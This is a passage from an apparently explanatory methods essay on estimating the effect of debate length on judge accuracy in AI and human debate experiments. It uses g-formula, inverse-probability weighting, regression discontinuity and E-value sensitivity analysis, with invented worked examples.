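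The number of careful readers still gives a little information about which questions are doubtful. About 59% of the questions came from the part of QuALITY with three such readers, and the rest from the part with five. If careful readers answer a question correctly 80% of the time, the chance that all of them answer it correctly is 51% with three readers and 33% with five, so doubtful questions are more likely in the three-reader group.

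### Questions that start with disagreement

With language models, an easy way to estimate a question's difficulty is to check whether several copies of a model disagree before they debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* calls a question contested if three copies of a model do not all give the same initial answer. This measures how hard the question is for the model more than how much the two sides can say about it.

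The study restricted one analysis to contested questions to find out why the copies' verdicts become more alike during a debate. They might be influencing each other, or some questions might simply be easy for every copy and others hard for every copy. The researchers converted the correlation ρ between the copies' correctness into a number of effective independent voters:

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

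After twelve rounds of debate on contested questions, three copies of a model were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model. When the copies instead reconsidered for twelve rounds without seeing one another's answers, as a control, they were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10. The formula implies correlations of about 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21 to 0.38 without it. Both conditions used the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

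A researcher studying chosen length could restrict the comparison in the same way, which would remove many, but not all, of the easy questions that end quickly under an agreement rule. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy yes-or-no questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. Three independent answers will split on 27% of the easy questions and 72% of the hard ones. If both types are equally common, just over a quarter of the contested questions are easy.

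The restriction also makes the initial answers look unusually bad. On the easy questions where the three copies split, the majority is right 90% of the time, but a fresh vote without debate would be right 97% of the time on the same questions. To credit debate with an improvement, a researcher needs a control group selected the same way, or a separate set of initial answers for classifying the questions.

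### Several debates on one question

When the same question is debated more than once, researchers can compare its shorter and longer debates without measuring how hard the question is. If one debate runs two rounds and another runs four, any fixed property of the question affects both. The average difference in accuracy across many such pairs therefore can't come from some questions being harder than others.

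The New York data are too sparse for this. At most about 48 questions had a second human debate. With the hypothetical distribution of lengths used earlier, the two debates would differ in length for about 36 of those questions. If 30% of these pairs also had different verdicts, only about 11 pairs would give any information about the effect of length.

Comparing pairs of debates on the same question would not remove the bias that comes from luck during the debate, even with thousands of pairs. In the earlier example with hints, all questions are equally hard and debates of every length are equally accurate. This comparison would therefore show no effect of length, although longer debates would be more accurate if the experimenter fixed the length.

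### Ratings collected after the debate

Participants' ratings of the evidence in the New York experiment may be a biased measure of difficulty, because everyone gave them after seeing the correct answer. The debaters rated the quality of the evidence in the story for each side, and the judge rated how compelling each debater's evidence had been. A judge who has just learned that they were wrong may well decide that the evidence was poor.

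Adjusting for difficulty ratings that participants give after their verdicts can introduce a bias where there was none. Suppose an experimenter assigns lengths at random, and accuracy is 70% after one round and 80% after three. Participants then call the question hard after 80% of wrong verdicts and 20% of right ones. The raw comparison correctly shows a gain of 10 points, but comparing debates with the same rating reduces the estimate to 7.

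### Why one regression isn't enough

Difficulty is fixed before the debate begins, whereas the judge's credence changes from round to round and influences whether there is another round. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes the same problem in HIV treatment. A patient's CD4 immune cell count helps predict both survival and whether the patient starts taking the drug zidovudine, and earlier treatment changes the count. Standard regression can therefore be biased whether or not it adjusts for the count.

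If a researcher regresses verdict correctness on debate length and leaves out credence, the estimate mixes the effect of extra rounds with the reasons for having them. Adding the final credence removes the effect of the rounds, because they improve verdicts by changing the judge's credence. If the judge is calibrated, the final credence already gives the probability that the verdict is right, so the regression would show no effect of length, however much the judge learned. Adjusting instead for the credence after round 1 accounts for the first decision to continue but not for later ones, which the judge makes with updated credences.

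The problem also arises in studies of hazardous work. James Robins introduced the g-formula in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986) and used it to reanalyse data on copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. Disabled workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, much as a judge's state of mind affects when a debate ends. Long exposure is therefore partly a sign of good health. Using the g-formula, Robins found that arsenic increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes combined, an effect that standard methods had missed.

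### The g-formula

The g-formula deals with one decision at a time. Let L_k be everything the researcher has recorded about a debate by the end of round k, such as the question's difficulty and the judge's credences so far. For round 2, the formula is

E[Y(2)] = Σ P(L₁) × E[Y(2) | L₁, K ≥ 2],

where the sum runs over all the states a debate can be in after round 1. The researcher uses the debates that continued from each state to estimate what would have happened in those that stopped there. Here is an invented example with 1,000 debates and two states.

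| Judge after round 1 | Debates | Right after round 1 | Continued | Right after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 500 | 450 | 100 | 92 |
| Doubtful | 500 | 300 | 400 | 280 |

This calculation assumes that, among confident judges and among doubtful ones, the debates that stopped and those that continued were equally accurate after round 1. Judges were right in 84% of the debates that stopped and 74.4% of those that continued to a second round. But after two rounds, confident judges were right 92% of the time and doubtful ones 70%. Since each group makes up half of all debates, the g-formula gives 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 70 = 81%. Accuracy after round 1 was 75%, so the second round adds six percentage points.

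For round 3, the calculation needs another step:

E[Y(3)] = Σ P(L₁) × Σ P(L₂ | L₁, K ≥ 2) × E[Y(3) | L₂, K ≥ 3].

The researcher starts with the states of all debates after round 1, works out which round-2 states would follow if every debate continued, and then works out how accurate the round-3 verdicts would be from each round-2 state.

With real credences there are far more than two states, and few debates in each. The researcher then has to model both how the credence changes from round to round and how accurate the verdicts are. According to *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021), this makes the g-formula more sensitive to errors in the model than weighting is.

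### Inverse-probability weights

Weighting requires only a model of the decision to continue. Let c_j be the probability that a debate in its recorded state continues after round j. A debate that ended after round k gets the weight

W = 1 / [c₁ × c₂ × … × c_(k−1) × (1 − c_k)],

which is one divided by the probability of the decisions that were actually made. If round k is the last one possible, c_k is zero. Robins and colleagues explain the weights as copies: a patient with a weight of 4 counts as four patients, and stands in for similar ones who had a different treatment.

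In the example with easy and hard questions, easy debates have a 40% chance of continuing after round 1 and a 25% chance of continuing after round 2. An easy debate therefore has a 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% chance of running three rounds, and gets a weight of 1/0.10, or 10, if it does. For hard debates these chances are 90% and 67%, so a debate has about a 60% chance of running three rounds and gets a weight of 1/0.6, or 1.67, if it does.

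| Ended after | Easy debates × weight | Hard debates × weight | Weighted right verdicts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 600 × 1.67 | 100 × 10 | 900 + 550 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| Round 2 | 300 × 3.33 | 300 × 3.33 | 940 + 620 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Round 3 | 100 × 10 | 600 × 1.67 | 960 + 680 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

After weighting, each row represents 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard debates, and accuracy matches the fixed-length curve.

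If the judge stated a credence after every round, the researcher can also use the round-k verdicts of longer debates. Every debate that reached round k then gets the weight 1 / (c₁ × … × c_(k−1)), with no factor for stopping, so round 1 needs no weights. For round 2 of the example, this again gives 78%, but from 1,300 debates instead of 600.

The researcher has to estimate the probabilities, usually with a logistic regression of each decision on the recorded state. The 154 human debates in New York contain 154 decisions to stop and about 260 to continue, enough for a simple model with a few variables. *Joint calibrated estimation of inverse probability of treatment and censoring weights* (2018) describes the aim of weighting as a population in which treatment no longer depends on the recorded history, given earlier treatment. This suggests checking that, after weighting, question difficulty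 and the credence after round 1 have about the same distribution at every debate length.

Large weights make the estimates noisy. After weighting, the 700 one-round debates in the example provide about as much information as 343 equally weighted ones, because the 100 hard debates carry half the total weight. In a sample of 154 debates, about eight hard debates would carry that half.

Robins and colleagues recommend stabilized weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with the overall probability of the same treatment. These weights make no difference when the researcher estimates a separate accuracy for every round, but they can reduce noise when the researcher assumes a simpler curve, such as a constant effect per round. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes such a model for medical visits, with one coefficient for the effect of treatment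 at one additional visit. For debates, that coefficient would be the average value of another round, but a researcher who assumed a constant value could not tell whether later rounds are worth less than early ones.

### What the corrections require

*Optimal Balancing of Time-Dependent Confounders for Marginal Structural Models* (2018) states two conditions for repeated treatments. Applied to debates that have reached round j, they are:

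- Sequential ignorability: among debates with the same recorded state L_j, the decision to stop or continue is independent of the potential outcomes Y(k).
- Positivity: 0 < P(stop after round j | L_j) < 1.

With human judges, ignorability fails if something unrecorded, such as a sense that one debater is evasive, influences both when a judge stops and how accurate the judge is. Differences in judges' skill matter too, so the model of stopping should include who the judge was. Robins and colleagues stress that no one can tell from the data whether such unrecorded influences exist. An experimenter can reduce the risk by asking judges after every round, before they decide whether to stop, how likely another round is to change their mind.

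Positivity means that at every recorded state, some debates stop and some continue. If judges who reach 99% always stop, there are no data on what a further round would do at that point. A researcher who uses interim verdicts needs only some chance of continuing at each state, because a longer debate includes the verdict of a shorter one. The randomized continuation described earlier satisfies both conditions because the software makes every decision at random, with a known probability.

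### Debates on either side of a threshold

Deterministic stopping rules violate positivity. In the sequential test that Morandi adapted, two debates with the same consensus scores always get the same decision, so the probability of continuing is either 0 or 1. Ignorability holds because only the recorded scores affect the decision. But computing the weights would require dividing by zero, and a fitted g-formula would have to extrapolate from debates with quite different scores.

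Debates close to the threshold offer a way round this. In one of Morandi's simulated settings, a first score of 0.75 leaves the running total just below the upper boundary, so the debate continues, whereas a score of 0.76 ends it. Two groups of debates with such similar scores should be about equally hard. With Λ₁ for the running total after round 1 and A for the upper boundary, the difference

lim(x↑A) E[Y(K) | Λ₁ = x] − lim(x↓A) E[Y(K) | Λ₁ = x]

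is the effect of continuing instead of stopping, for debates right at the boundary. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

The researcher has to account for how accuracy changes with score on each side of the boundary. Suppose accuracy after round 1 is 80% at the boundary and rises by one point for every 0.01 in the score, and that continuing adds four points. Debates that scored up to 0.05 below the boundary will end with an average accuracy of about 81.5%, and those up to 0.05 above it with 82.5%, so continuing appears to lower accuracy by one point. Fitting a line on each side and extending both to the boundary gives 84% and 80%, the correct difference of four points.

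If the software records a verdict after every round, the researcher can instead compare the verdicts before and after round 2 in debates just below the boundary. The debates just above the boundary then serve as a check, because accuracy after round 1 should not jump there.

Either way, the estimate applies only near the threshold. A designer can use it to decide whether to move the threshold a little, but not to judge whether debates with a first score of 0.95 would benefit from more rounds. The estimate also requires enough debates on both sides of the threshold. Morandi's experiments with real models don't have enough, because almost every debate on a given benchmark got the same decision after round 1.

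This design suits software better than human judges. If a debate ends when the judge states a credence of 90%, a judge who wants to stop can state 90% instead of 89%. The judges on either side of the threshold would then differ in how much they wanted to continue.

### How strong a hidden signal would have to be

Since no test can rule out unrecorded difficulty, a researcher can ask how much of it would overturn the result. One measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced for a single treatment. It is the smallest association, expressed as a ratio, that a hidden variable must have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio RR:

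E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the example with easy and hard questions, judges are wrong in 15% of one-round debates and 28% of three-round debates. The ratio is 1.87, so the E-value is 3.1. Difficulty is easily strong enough to explain the difference, because hard questions are six times as common among the three-round debates, and judges are wrong 4.5 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones after one round and eight times as often after three. But the E-value depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Counting right verdicts instead of wrong ones gives a ratio of 85/72 = 1.18 and an E-value of 1.6.

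A hidden variable can affect each of the repeated decisions in a debate. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (Sium, 2026) extends the E-value to such decisions by assuming that their biases multiply. If the biases are equally strong at T decisions, RR^(1/T) replaces RR in the formula. In Sium's simulation, the observed ratio was 1.73. To explain it away, a hidden variable acting at one time point would need associations of 2.85, while hidden variables acting at both time points would need associations of only 1.96. A three-round debate has two decisions to continue, so the E-value of 3.1 falls to about 2.1 per decision.

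An E-value measures the strength of a hidden influence but not its direction. Sium's simulated confounders made the effect look smaller than it was.

In the g-formula example, the corrected estimate is that a second round raised accuracy from 75% to 81%. This assumes that judges would have been right in 87.6% of the 500 debates that stopped if those debates had gone another round. The gain disappears if that figure is 12 points too high and the true one is 75.6%. Judges were right in 84% of those debates when they stopped, so the extra round would have had to spoil 42 more verdicts than it corrected.

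Suppose a hidden sign of trouble lowers round-2 accuracy by d points. Suppose also that, among debates with the same stated confidence, the share with this sign is higher by m in those that stopped than in those that continued. The estimate for the stopped debates is then too high by d × m points. A sign that lowers accuracy by 30 points would have to be 40 percentage points more common among the stopped debates to erase the gain.

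The judge's stated confidence provides a comparison for the hidden sign. Confident and doubtful judges differ by 22 points in round-2 accuracy, and judges were confident in 80% of the debates that stopped and 20% of those that continued. The product of these two differences is 22 × 0.6 = 13.2 points, so the hidden sign would have to matter almost as much as the judge's confidence, and it would also have to make judges stop. If hidden doubt made them continue, the stopped debates would be easier than they looked, and the true gain from a second round would be more than six points.
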